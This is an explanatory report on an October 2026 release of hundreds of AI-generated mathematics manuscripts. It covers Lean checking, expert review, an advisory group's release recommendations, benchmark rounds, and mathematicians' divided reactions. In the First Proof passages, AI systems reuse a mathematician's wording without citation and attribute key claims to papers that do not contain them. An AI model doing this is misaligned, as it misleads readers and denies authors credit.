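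On 12 November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet run such tests systematically on many of the October papers. He had no reason to think any would fail. OpenAI's own formalization catalogue marked the review status of its entries as "unchecked" in October, according to *What the Machine Invented*. The catalogue also omits a result on Naimark's problem, a question about infinite-dimensional algebras, although another file in the repository describes that result as fully formalized.

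### Proofs that depend on other manuscripts

The sign error invalidated three papers because two of them used a construction from the third. OpenAI's proof about equations with solutions in fractions is vulnerable in the same way because it relies on two other October manuscripts that no one outside OpenAI had confirmed at release.

Each additional manuscript that an argument relies on lowers the chance that the whole argument is correct. If three manuscripts each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.9³, or about 73%. The 90% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real error rate.

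An error can affect several papers when they share a method, just as it can when one paper cites another. Family 285 contains three papers with counterexamples to well-known conjectures about infinite groups, including the Baum–Connes conjecture. All three use the same construction and none has a Lean proof, so one defect in the construction could affect the whole family. Other manuscripts depend on recent preprints by people outside OpenAI. The counterexample to the nearby Lagrangian conjecture, a question about the geometry behind classical mechanics, uses several from 2025 and 2026.

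Lean removes the problem only if it checks every result the proof depends on. A Lean proof can assume a theorem from another manuscript, but then it shows only that the new result is true if the assumed theorem is. A reader can check for this by using Lean to list the assumptions behind a theorem and by looking for unproved results among the conditions in its statement.

Mathematicians are beginning to use the October theorems, so an error in one of the proofs could affect other work. A paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for quadratic number systems uses one of the two unconfirmed theorems, and would need a new argument for that step if OpenAI's proof turned out to be wrong.

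### What other mathematicians have checked

Experts have studied a few of the proofs closely. They had worked through the argument for the 7/8 theorem by the time Quanta wrote about it in October, and Banks verified every line of a reworked version of the shorter proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programs where mathematicians can study major AI results.

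Other people have proved some of the same theorems in different ways. Bhargava and Burungale did so for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, without using either of the unconfirmed manuscripts. Three other preprints from 2026 prove the scalar case of Crouzeix's conjecture, which limits how large a polynomial of a matrix can be. OpenAI's version also allows the polynomial's coefficients to be matrices, and it has a Lean proof. For Naimark's problem, a preprint by Tanaka gave the same answer on 22 September, two weeks before the release.

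A separate proof confirms the answer, but not OpenAI's argument for it. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate lemmas, rather than only the theorem.

How well a follow-up paper checks a proof depends on how much of the proof its author had to work through. Liu had to work through the estimates behind the 7/8 theorem to show how far they could go, and would have had a good chance of noticing a serious mistake. A paper that assumes the 7/8 theorem and derives a consequence provides almost no check on it, but citation counts for the October papers will include both kinds.

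Some manuscripts will be very hard to check by reading alone. Family 309 claims to settle which elements of a certain family exist in the stable homotopy groups of spheres, which describe how spheres of high dimension can wrap around one another. *What the Machine Invented* points to about 1,700 lines of calculation that a reader would have to verify. Several steps give results that are correct only up to an unspecified nonzero factor, but the proof then uses those results in a test where the sign matters. Another part of the proof solves a system with 23,384 unknowns, but the manuscript supplies no code, even though it has a section on reproducibility.

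### Automatic formalization

Before this summer, attempts to translate proofs into Lean with AI, a process called **autoformalization**, had produced poor results. In May, Meta published a paper on the formalization of 26 mathematics textbooks, and Quanta Magazine describes the work as "riddled with errors".

According to Quanta's report of 11 November, the change came in the summer. By November, Anthropic's agents had cut their time for Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days to 30 hours. In early November Axiom announced four large projects. It had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the Stacks Project (a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry), the Weil conjectures, and seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta that the company had "done impressive things".

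The 50 theorems from the *Annals* provide a more systematic measure. By 2 October, Axiom's system had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40 of them. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 34, and one built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 33. These theorems already had published proofs, so the systems didn't have to discover why they were true. Formalizing an October manuscript is a similar task if its written proof is correct, but otherwise the system has to repair the proof or give up.

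In September, Buzzard predicted that AI would soon formalize new research "on the fly". A referee who receives a Lean proof with a paper doesn't need to search the proof for errors, and can concentrate on the statement, the definitions and whether the result is new. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, but people still do most of the statement checking, and OpenAI released hundreds of theorems on a single day.

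As formalization gets faster, readers will also be able to infer more from a missing Lean proof. In October they could infer little, because OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs. If a famous result still has none after several groups have tried to formalize it, the two likely explanations are that Mathlib lacks definitions the proof needs or that the attempts exposed a gap in the argument.

### Which results can be relied on

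The kind of checking a result has had is a better guide than its fame or the length of its proof.

| Checking so far | Example | What you can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof, a short statement that outsiders have read, and an outside run | No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 | The theorem |
| A separate proof by other people | No algorithm decides which equations have solutions in fractions | The answer, but not every step of OpenAI's argument |
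| Lean proof of the main theorem | The Unique Games Conjecture | The theorem as written in Lean, so read the statement before using it |
| Lean proof of only part of the result | Lech's multiplicity conjecture | The part that Lean covers |
| Written proof only | The three Baum–Connes papers | Nothing yet, unless you check the argument yourself |

At release, at least half of the 372 results were in the last two rows. Most of them may well be correct, since OpenAI has withdrawn only three manuscripts and the mistakes in the 11 papers were repairable. But a mathematician who builds on one of these results should state it as an assumption, so that readers can tell which theorems depend on it if it turns out to be false. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did this with the unproved conjectures in their version of the argument about fractions.

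## How did mathematicians judge the results and the way they were released?

Many mathematicians admired the October results but objected to how OpenAI had produced and published them. More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge, a technology news site, and used words like "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). These words could describe the mathematics or the release, and people who agreed about one often disagreed about the other.

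### Praise for the mathematics

Scott Aaronson called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, he listed about a dozen results and wrote that any of them alone could have been "result of the year" in some area.

One of them is a faster way to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each. It takes about n^2.25 steps, while Aaronson gives the earlier record as about n^2.373. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2.3 times fewer steps for tables with 1,000 rows. Aaronson says the method is completely different from the one behind the earlier record. Another result settles a question he had cared about since 1998, on how much less of its input a quantum computer has to read than an ordinary computer that can make random choices. If the quantum computer needs q reads, the ordinary one may need almost q⁴, and earlier work had shown that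 it never needs much more.

Number theorists were just as impressed by the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari also rated it highly. Leech and colleagues rated at least three of the October results as "Fields Medal level".

They also ask whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. They quote a more restrained alternative from a post by Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who had spoken at OpenAI's August meeting: "the most significant measure of the impact of […] a technology over a decade".

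The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström went further, writing in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that arguably nothing so earth-shattering had ever happened in mathematics. But he also wrongly described each of the 722 papers as the solution of a famous open problem. His judgment carries more weight in percolation theory, which studies when random gaps in a material connect well enough for a fluid to pass through. He links to five manuscripts on percolation problems that he had worked hard on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s.

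Nearly all these comments date from the first few days, when people had read the list of theorems but few of the proofs. The hosts of Proofs and Prompts asked for the community's "gut feeling", and contributors chose to write in, so the collection is not a survey. It is good evidence that specialists considered the problems important and hard, but it can't show how good the proofs are.

### Complaints about ideas, writing and references

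Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, expected it to take mathematicians months to find out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or are "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques".

The first proofs that experts examined varied in originality. Alexander Dunn thought the 7/8 proof combined known ideas, while Dana Moshkovitz considered the construction in the Unique Games proof completely new. A proof that only combines known ideas can still be valuable if nobody had managed to combine them before.

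The writing drew more consistent criticism. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz called the Unique Games manuscript "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing. Other manuscripts leave out necessary references. For example, the one on equations with solutions in fractions doesn't cite Pheidas. Readers of such papers can't easily tell which ideas are new, even if Lean has confirmed the theorem.

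After a quick look, Henry Wilton thought the manuscripts varied wildly in quality. He expected to need months to check and digest them. Moshkovitz, despite her complaints, thought mathematicians could learn a lot "from the aliens". She could imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, because AI could help them check their ideas and carry them out.

### How the Advisory Group came about

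On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, in which they objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The group's website, AGMAI, which takes its name from the group's initials, lists nine members:

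- François Charles, ENS-PSL in Paris
- Camillo De Lellis, Institute for Advanced Study and GSSI
- Timothy Gowers, Collège de France and Cambridge
- Martin Hairer, EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London
- Nikhil Srivastava, Berkeley
- Ulrike Tillmann, Oxford
- Ravi Vakil, Stanford
- Edward Witten, Institute for Advanced Study
- Melanie Matchett Wood, Harvard

The group announced itself on 21 September, the day OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems. Wood said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the group would advise any AI company that needed its help.

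Hairer responded to doubts about AGMAI's independence the next day. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that only the nine members take part in its discussions and that no company pays them. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical, legal and press support. The members have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements.

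OpenAI therefore influenced who first discussed the idea, but it neither controls the group's advice nor has to follow it. Hairer acknowledged that companies could ignore the group or use its words for publicity. He joined anyway because he and the other medallists had asked companies to address the problem urgently. He thought that refusing to talk when a company asked for help would have been hypocritical and would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as luddites. Jérôme Buzzi replied in a comment that OpenAI could easily have hired academic mathematicians if it had wanted to meet academic standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize among themselves.

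### What the group recommended and what OpenAI did

AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released the manuscripts. AGMAI first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the document is advice for companies that still do this.

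More than 600 mathematicians had answered the group's call for feedback, and the members write that a "clear plurality" supported the recommendations. A plurality may be less than half. The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the profession.

The group says that a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. The table lists the group's conditions for papers that nobody understands yet.

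| Recommendation | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Defended the practice | No |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing "more than 100" | Mostly |
| Search the literature and cite the first source of each idea | Left gaps and promised better citations | Partly |
| Write in the usual style, with friendly introductions | Published papers of very uneven quality | Partly |
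| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository | No |
| Record later changes | Set up a public history file | Yes |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" | No |
| Publish prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Did so for 10 of 372 | For 2.7% |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave one average, as hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly |
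| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published many Lean proofs and promised more | Partly |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of attempts, about 4,000 | Mostly |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no explanation in its announcement | No |
| Pay for work to understand the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs | Promised |

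OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's advice, and the table supports that modest claim. The company also conceded one of the failures, saying it was still looking for a community-hosted alternative to GitHub that would meet the group's guidelines.

The group accepted that write-ups by current models might not match human standards of attribution and exposition, but it wanted companies to do their best with the models they had. OpenAI had only a week after the recommendations appeared, though it had been consulting the group before that. Searching the literature for all 722 manuscripts in that week would have meant covering more than 100 a day, which a company with thousands of agents could probably have managed for a first search. The later corrections and promises suggest that OpenAI knew there was more to do.

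OpenAI's 42% figure for formalization is probably a share of the 719 manuscripts rather than of the 372 results. According to Signal Desk, OpenAI gave it as 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, and 300 is close to Kevin Buzzard's November count of theorems with Lean code.

Wilton correctly complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems. He also said it had not shared its failure rate, but this was wrong, since the company published the number of attempts.

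He also objected that OpenAI named no authors and submitted nothing to journals. The Advisory Group recommends submitting a paper to a journal only if a mathematician fully understands it, so he was asking for more than the group does. If nobody at OpenAI understood a manuscript, naming an employee as its author would have broken the norm that authors answer for their work.

### Should a company have to explain how it found a proof?

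Peter Woit of Columbia University had asked for this kind of disclosure on 9 September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026). He argued that anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should describe exactly how, just as an experimental scientist describes an experiment. In his view, this would let other mathematicians adopt the method, help settle disputes over priority, and show whether a result came from a bare prompt or needed human insight.

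A commenter called Andrew objected that a computer-checked proof is already easier to reproduce than most mathematics. Andrew added that nobody asks people to document how they had an idea, and that an account of years of notebooks followed by a sudden thought would not help anyone repeat the process. Woit answered that reproducibility was not his main concern, and that mathematicians need to understand the new tools to decide how to deal with them.

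Readers could learn from the prompt how much help OpenAI gave the model, which they can't learn from a Lean file. Andrew is right, though, that they don't need the prompt to check a proof.

Disclosure would not give other mathematicians the model itself, but the group's recommendations also cover access. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, summarizes the aim as avoiding a hierarchy between those who have the technology and those who don't. In a Mastodon post, Capucci (2026) welcomed the group's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

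### Work that the release overtook

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release the next day in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao republished on his blog. The association called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It accused the company of total disregard for research norms for ignoring the Advisory Group's first request. The association is right that OpenAI rejected the central recommendation, but "total" is too strong because the company followed some of the others.

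Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries and stood to lose. They give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He wrote that people had expected AI to disrupt this, but the release came as a "tsunami" that left no time to prepare. He also considered it unjust that OpenAI's valuable models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available for free.

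The Straits Times reported that experts expected graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval. Doctoral students may spend several years on one problem and normally need a new result to graduate. Henry Bradford, writing in Proofs and Prompts, worried that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to spend the years it takes to become good at research. He wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for a young scholar to become established.

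Established researchers also lost problems they had spent years on, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games Conjecture. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been getting close to another October result, a proof that a certain simple kind of quantum circuit can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. That question dated from 1999. A researcher with a permanent job can move to another problem, but a fourth-year doctoral student may not have time.

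Such a student could still write a thesis that simplifies, explains or extends the new proof, as Bhargava and Burungale did for equations in fractions. But follow-up work can also become obsolete quickly, as Liu's improvement of the 7/8 bound for the zeta function did within six weeks.

A list of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve would help students choose which problems to work on. The next model might still solve a problem on the list, but students would at least know that this one had failed. The Advisory Group asked companies only for the number of failures, so OpenAI could follow the advice without publishing such a list.

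### The case for publishing at once

The Advisory Group wanted companies to publish significant results as soon as possible once they had them. This is consistent with asking them not to produce such results. After a model has solved a problem, keeping the proof secret doesn't restore the problem's value to the people working on it, and they continue without knowing it has been solved.

For two weeks in September, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had resolved more than 100 problems but not which ones. Someone close to solving one of them had to choose between rushing out a paper and risking being second. The rumor about the Unique Games Conjecture had already caused one such rush.

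OpenAI could have published the list of solved problems immediately and the papers one field at a time, after improving them. That would have warned students early and given specialists more time to read. But OpenAI had already angered mathematicians in September by announcing results without proofs, and the group asked about this situation in its survey. A slower release would also have delayed papers that build on the results, such as the one by Bhargava and Burungale.

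Aaronson considered it untenable to demand that nobody use AI on mathematicians' open problems. He argued that the critics had not shown that such restraint would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, even a company that people hate. He also thought nobody could enforce the restriction, because anyone with a subscription to an AI service would soon have similar capabilities.

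The association had written that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson said this was as if the English mathematician G. H. Hardy had responded to the pages of unfamiliar identities Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him by asking who had requested them. The comparison is a fair defense of uninvited results but a less convincing defense of the release, because Ramanujan then spent years working with Hardy, while OpenAI's manuscripts have no author who can give a talk or answer questions.

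Aaronson's last argument is the hardest for the critics to answer. A promise by OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and Anthropic's mathematicians were also solving famous problems. The Advisory Group addressed its request to every company that tests private models, but it has no power over any of them. Aaronson still wants mathematicians and computer scientists to keep pressing companies to behave better, both in research and in how fast they develop AI.

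### Is solving a famous problem only a proxy?

The 25 medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solution is only a proxy for it. Hairer wrote that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the medallists' declaration by 22 September.

A proxy is an easy measurement used in place of a harder one. An exam grade is a proxy for what a student knows, but it stops being a good one if the student gets the answers beforehand. Proving a famous conjecture used to be excellent evidence of understanding, because a person had to understand the proof to find it and defend it to colleagues.

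The October release broke that connection. Counting solved problems on 7 October would have shown a huge advance, although human understanding had hardly changed.

Over the following weeks, some of the proofs led to understanding, including those of the 7/8 theorem and the theorem about solutions in fractions. So a solution that nobody understands can still be a useful starting point, and the medallists' argument would be wrong if it meant that such solutions are worthless.

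But this took additional work by people who knew the subject, and they started with some of the most famous results. A small number of specialists must divide their attention among the other manuscripts, so it may be years before anyone carefully reads a theorem on a narrow technical question. The number of solved problems can keep growing faster than mathematicians can understand the proofs, as the medallists' argument implies.

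OpenAI's announcement also fits their description of how companies use mathematics. The company wrote that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences so that it could develop better tools for those fields. In such an evaluation, a correct answer is enough to show progress, whether or not anyone learns from it.

In Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams agreed that the goal must always be human understanding, and pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making. But he thought the ability to solve problems no longer distinguished mathematicians from other people, and he found that sad. Roman Sauer warned against retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human, because that would leave mathematicians with a shrinking role. He wanted a much broader idea of what a mathematician does.

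### Altman's answer and OpenAI's promises

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 29 October on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He acknowledged the disruption but argued that the work had to continue. He said, "On net, the world deserves to understand how the universe works", and added that he had "empathy for the method". Landymore reports in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (2026) that this was the first time Altman had directly addressed the company's effect on mathematicians.

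Altman's argument supports solving the problems and publishing the answers, but it does not justify omitting citations or withholding prompts, since OpenAI could provide both without solving fewer problems. His argument also relies on the word "understand", which his critics question by asking who will do the understanding and who will pay for it.

OpenAI has promised money for that work. The Advisory Group had recommended that existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the companies, decide how to spend such money. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million partnership to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The partner is probably OpenAI, because its name appears in the file name of the announcement's illustration. If so, and if the foundation chooses the projects, the arrangement looks close to what the group wanted. The sum is almost four times $4 million, the highest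 estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for all 4,000 attempts.

OpenAI promised better citations and writing in future releases, and promised to revise its standards in response to feedback. It set no deadlines, did not promise to publish the prompts for every result, and did not agree to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

Its November paper on the Fourier transform came with Lean proofs of both main bounds, so it was more fully formalized than most of the October manuscripts. But formalizing one paper is much easier than preparing hundreds for release on the same day.

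## Why are mathematicians at Harvard and elsewhere divided over AI in their work?

Mathematicians disagree about AI partly because they want different things from a proof. Some mainly want to know whether a statement is true, others want to understand why it is true, and others care most about who gets the credit. Tang and Zhao (2026) reported all these concerns in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, after The Harvard Crimson interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematics faculty, researchers and lecturers.

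The article appeared on 21 October, two weeks after the release, but was prompted by OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The interviews are about AI in mathematics generally, so they don't show what people at Harvard thought of the October manuscripts.

### What the Harvard mathematicians said

Melanie Matchett Wood, a member of the Advisory Group, wants mathematicians to use AI to increase human understanding but "not to replace it". She warned against giving up knowledge and letting it be stored only in machines.

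Ahsan Khan, a research associate at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA), cares more about whether a result is accurate than about how someone found it. He said that if somebody can tell you the equations of general relativity, it doesn't matter whether they came from Einstein, Hilbert or ChatGPT.

Khan's example works well because the equations are short and physicists can use them without knowing how anyone found them. Many theorems are similar, since an engineer or a number theorist can apply a correct bound without reading its proof. Wood's concern applies more to the proof itself. Mathematicians often value a proof for a method they can use elsewhere, which they can't do if nobody understands the proof.

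Lorenzo Riva, also at CMSA, has avoided AI in his research, largely because models might plagiarize his work. He thinks authors should be able to decide whether companies train models on their papers. Avoiding AI keeps his drafts out of a company's chat logs, but he acknowledged that it can't protect papers he has posted online.

Tomer Schlank, a Harvard professor, uses AI and finds it most effective for searching the literature and writing code. But he has "serious concerns" about the ethics of using it to solve mathematical problems, because AI companies' profit motive conflicts with the pursuit of knowledge. Michał Szachniewicz, a research fellow, uses AI for routine tasks like cleaning up lecture notes and prefers to discuss problems with other mathematicians.

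Most of the people quoted on AI in research accept it for some tasks but disagree about which ones. A dozen interviews can't show how common each view is, even within Harvard.

### The First Proof tests

Some people at Harvard complained that AI proofs can lack citations and thorough explanations, which makes them hard to evaluate. A week earlier, on 14 October, First Proof (2026) had published results from the third round of an independent test, which measured both weaknesses in five AI systems working on ten research problems.

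Four mathematicians run First Proof: Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, and Lauren Williams of Harvard. Srivastava is also on the Advisory Group. For each round they collect problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not made public, so the systems can't look up the answers and the referees have a human proof for comparison. In the third round these proofs could be up to 12 pages long.

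The organizers ran all the systems themselves between 2 and 5 October. Each system had 24 hours, with one attempt at each problem and no human input. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymized solutions. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. Wrong answers could earn negative scores, so leaving a problem blank could be better than answering it incorrectly.

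One of the five systems was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own. The other four were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times, divide a problem into steps and check the work. An academic team built the best harness, ProofCouncil, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Together, the five systems solved all ten.

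The scores for writing were much worse. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. The fifth system used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. The system cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every solution it submitted.

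First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round in June. The June scores in the table are calculated from that difference. The costs are for all ten problems.

| System | Round | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil | June | 7 | $3,200 | $457 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
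| OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 | $36 | $5 |

In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) reports June scores of six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT. The scores are ranges because, in borderline cases, referees had to decide whether a flaw was minor enough to accept the proof.

The scores alone are weak evidence of improvement because each round has only ten problems, and the problems change between rounds. A system that solves 70% of such problems would get nine or more right in about 15% of rounds. The fall in cost is stronger evidence because it is so large, though it also depends on the problems. In October, ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra and solved two more problems, at about $926 for each extra problem. First Proof is concerned that such costs could become a barrier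 to basic research.

The June round also shows why a correct solution can be a poor paper. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, told referees to rate any comprehensible, correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were. Referees often found that AI systems had worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. In some solutions, a key claim was called "standard" or attributed to papers that did not contain it.

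Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed one of the June problems. He had previously proved that a paper strip one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to make a smooth Möbius band. His new problem asked for the same limit in a setting where the published theorem did not apply directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his old proof. Several solutions reused his wording, sometimes line by line, along with his labels and terms he had invented, such as "T-patterns", but never cited the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that referees would have flagged a person who did this for plagiarism. Riva therefore has reason to worry about his own papers.

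These tests cover only publicly available models, not the internal model that produced OpenAI's October manuscripts. The problems were also known to have fairly short proofs, unlike most open problems. But under controlled conditions, the referees found the same weaknesses in references and exposition that readers found in the October manuscripts.

### The MIT discussion and the "AI vegans"

On 16 November four mathematicians discussed AI in a packed lecture hall at MIT: Jacopo Borga of MIT, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, Michael Hopkins of Harvard and Bryna Kra of Northwestern University (*Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, WebWire's copy of an MIT article).

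Kra said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years, which she found exciting and scary. She expects proof production to matter less, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first. Hopkins answered that even without that credit, "people are going to want to be pioneers", which will be hard in areas AI has already explored. Kra replied that people could be pioneers in other ways, such as explaining how a proof came about.

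Hopkins was also the harshest critic of AI-written proofs. "The papers themselves are nonsense", he said, and he still sees a difference between AI and human mathematics. His criticism is more plausible if he meant that the papers are unreadable or full of what he called "strange ideas". He would be wrong about the many theorems that Lean has checked if he meant that the proofs are incorrect.

Buckmaster shared Wood's concern, although he had relied heavily on several AI models in his own work on fluid equations. He said that for mathematics to be important, "it has to have human understanding". The panelists, including Borga, had already noticed a subtle shift in what people expect of mathematicians, from undergraduates to established researchers.

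The article contrasts mathematicians who embrace AI with "AI vegans", who choose not to use it. Riva's approach to research would fit this description. In their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) of MIT's mathematics department also use the term and ask colleagues to respect that choice. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly recommends keeping ways to contribute to mathematics that don't depend on AI tools. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry attended the summit on 22 and 23 October.

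Colleagues' respect alone may not be enough to make refusing AI a realistic choice. If departments hire whoever proves the most theorems, a young mathematician who refuses to use it will be at a disadvantage.

British mathematicians are also divided. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green opened a Royal Society meeting that autumn by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

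### David Bessis and the theorem economy

In April, six months before the release, David Bessis argued that mathematicians had made themselves vulnerable to AI by rewarding the wrong thing. By his account, definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

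Bessis uses his own career as an example. He considers one theorem from his unpublished preprint among his best results, yet its proof was easy and took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he settled the conjecture that earned him the credit.

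Mathematicians earn credit for theorems in this system because others can see who proved what and compare how hard it was. If AI makes theorems easy to produce, they stop being a useful measure of people. But the work Bessis values most would still need doing, so he subtitled the essay "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it".

The second half of the argument depends on AI being worse at concepts than at proofs, which nobody has measured well. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they had no concrete proposal for testing how well AI does it. The new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that a model can sometimes invent a useful tool. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually become better than people even at choosing questions.

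Bessis makes a stronger case about rewards. He noticed the problem in his own field's habits, and it would remain even if AI stopped improving. A department that gave more credit for definitions and explanations would be rewarding useful work whether or not AI keeps improving.

### Choosing a research problem

Mathematicians choosing a problem now have to consider whether someone will solve it with AI first. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey by three MIT mathematicians (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), includes an account from a member of a lab that had decided to work without much AI. The lab presented unfinished research to a visiting graduate student, who then privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The lab member was not surprised that AI could solve the problem, but found it unnerving that the visitor had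 tried without saying so.

Such incidents make it risky to discuss unfinished work, which is how many collaborations begin. Harvard CMSA recommends crediting independent proofs and partial progress even when they overlap with an AI-generated result. This would reduce the loss for someone who is beaten to a result, but it wouldn't make the visitor's behavior more acceptable.

Problems that AI can't solve are also hard to identify, because the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI. In June, no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT that had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time. But one system solved a problem about random equations that had occupied three specialists for four or five weeks, using an approach that was new to them.

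Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI did best when a problem resembled one in the literature. A student could try to avoid such problems, but that may no longer help, since every problem in the October round was solved by at least one system.

Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that mathematicians shift to interpreting AI-generated results, repairing and formalizing the existing literature, and developing new forms of exposition. Their essay is dated 5 October, the day before OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts that need this kind of work.

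András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not shield open problems from AI just to protect a familiar way of working. He admits that he fears for his own job, but thinks many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research. He does not address how a doctoral student who has lost a project to AI should finish a degree.

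Some mathematicians are leaving. Jacob Tsimerman, a new Fields medallist, announced at the medallists' press conference that he was moving to OpenAI, Scientific American reported. Other mathematicians, in the MIT survey, were considering a move to AI safety or more applied subjects.

### Training students

Several introductory courses at Harvard banned technology during classes and sections this fall. Brendan Kelly, who directs the introductory program, told the Crimson that he wants to balance AI tools with meaningful learning. At a Harvard summit in September, 24 mathematicians recommended assessing students more in person, both in writing and orally, and training them to use AI in research.

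These recommendations are compatible because they serve different purposes. A student who has to explain an argument at a blackboard can't hand in a model's answer. The student will later need the same understanding to notice when a model's argument glosses over the hardest step. Etingof and Gerovitch also favor oral examinations and propose research labs where people think together and carefully check what AI produces.

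Research training is harder to protect. One respondent to the MIT survey wrote a first paper because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations to generalize an earlier result. The respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor. ChatGPT could probably do those calculations now, but the respondent urged mathematicians to keep giving such projects to doctoral students.

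This means choosing a slower method for the student's sake. That is normal in teaching, where everyone does exercises with known answers. It is less natural in research, where the older student also wants to finish the paper and may be competing with people who use AI.

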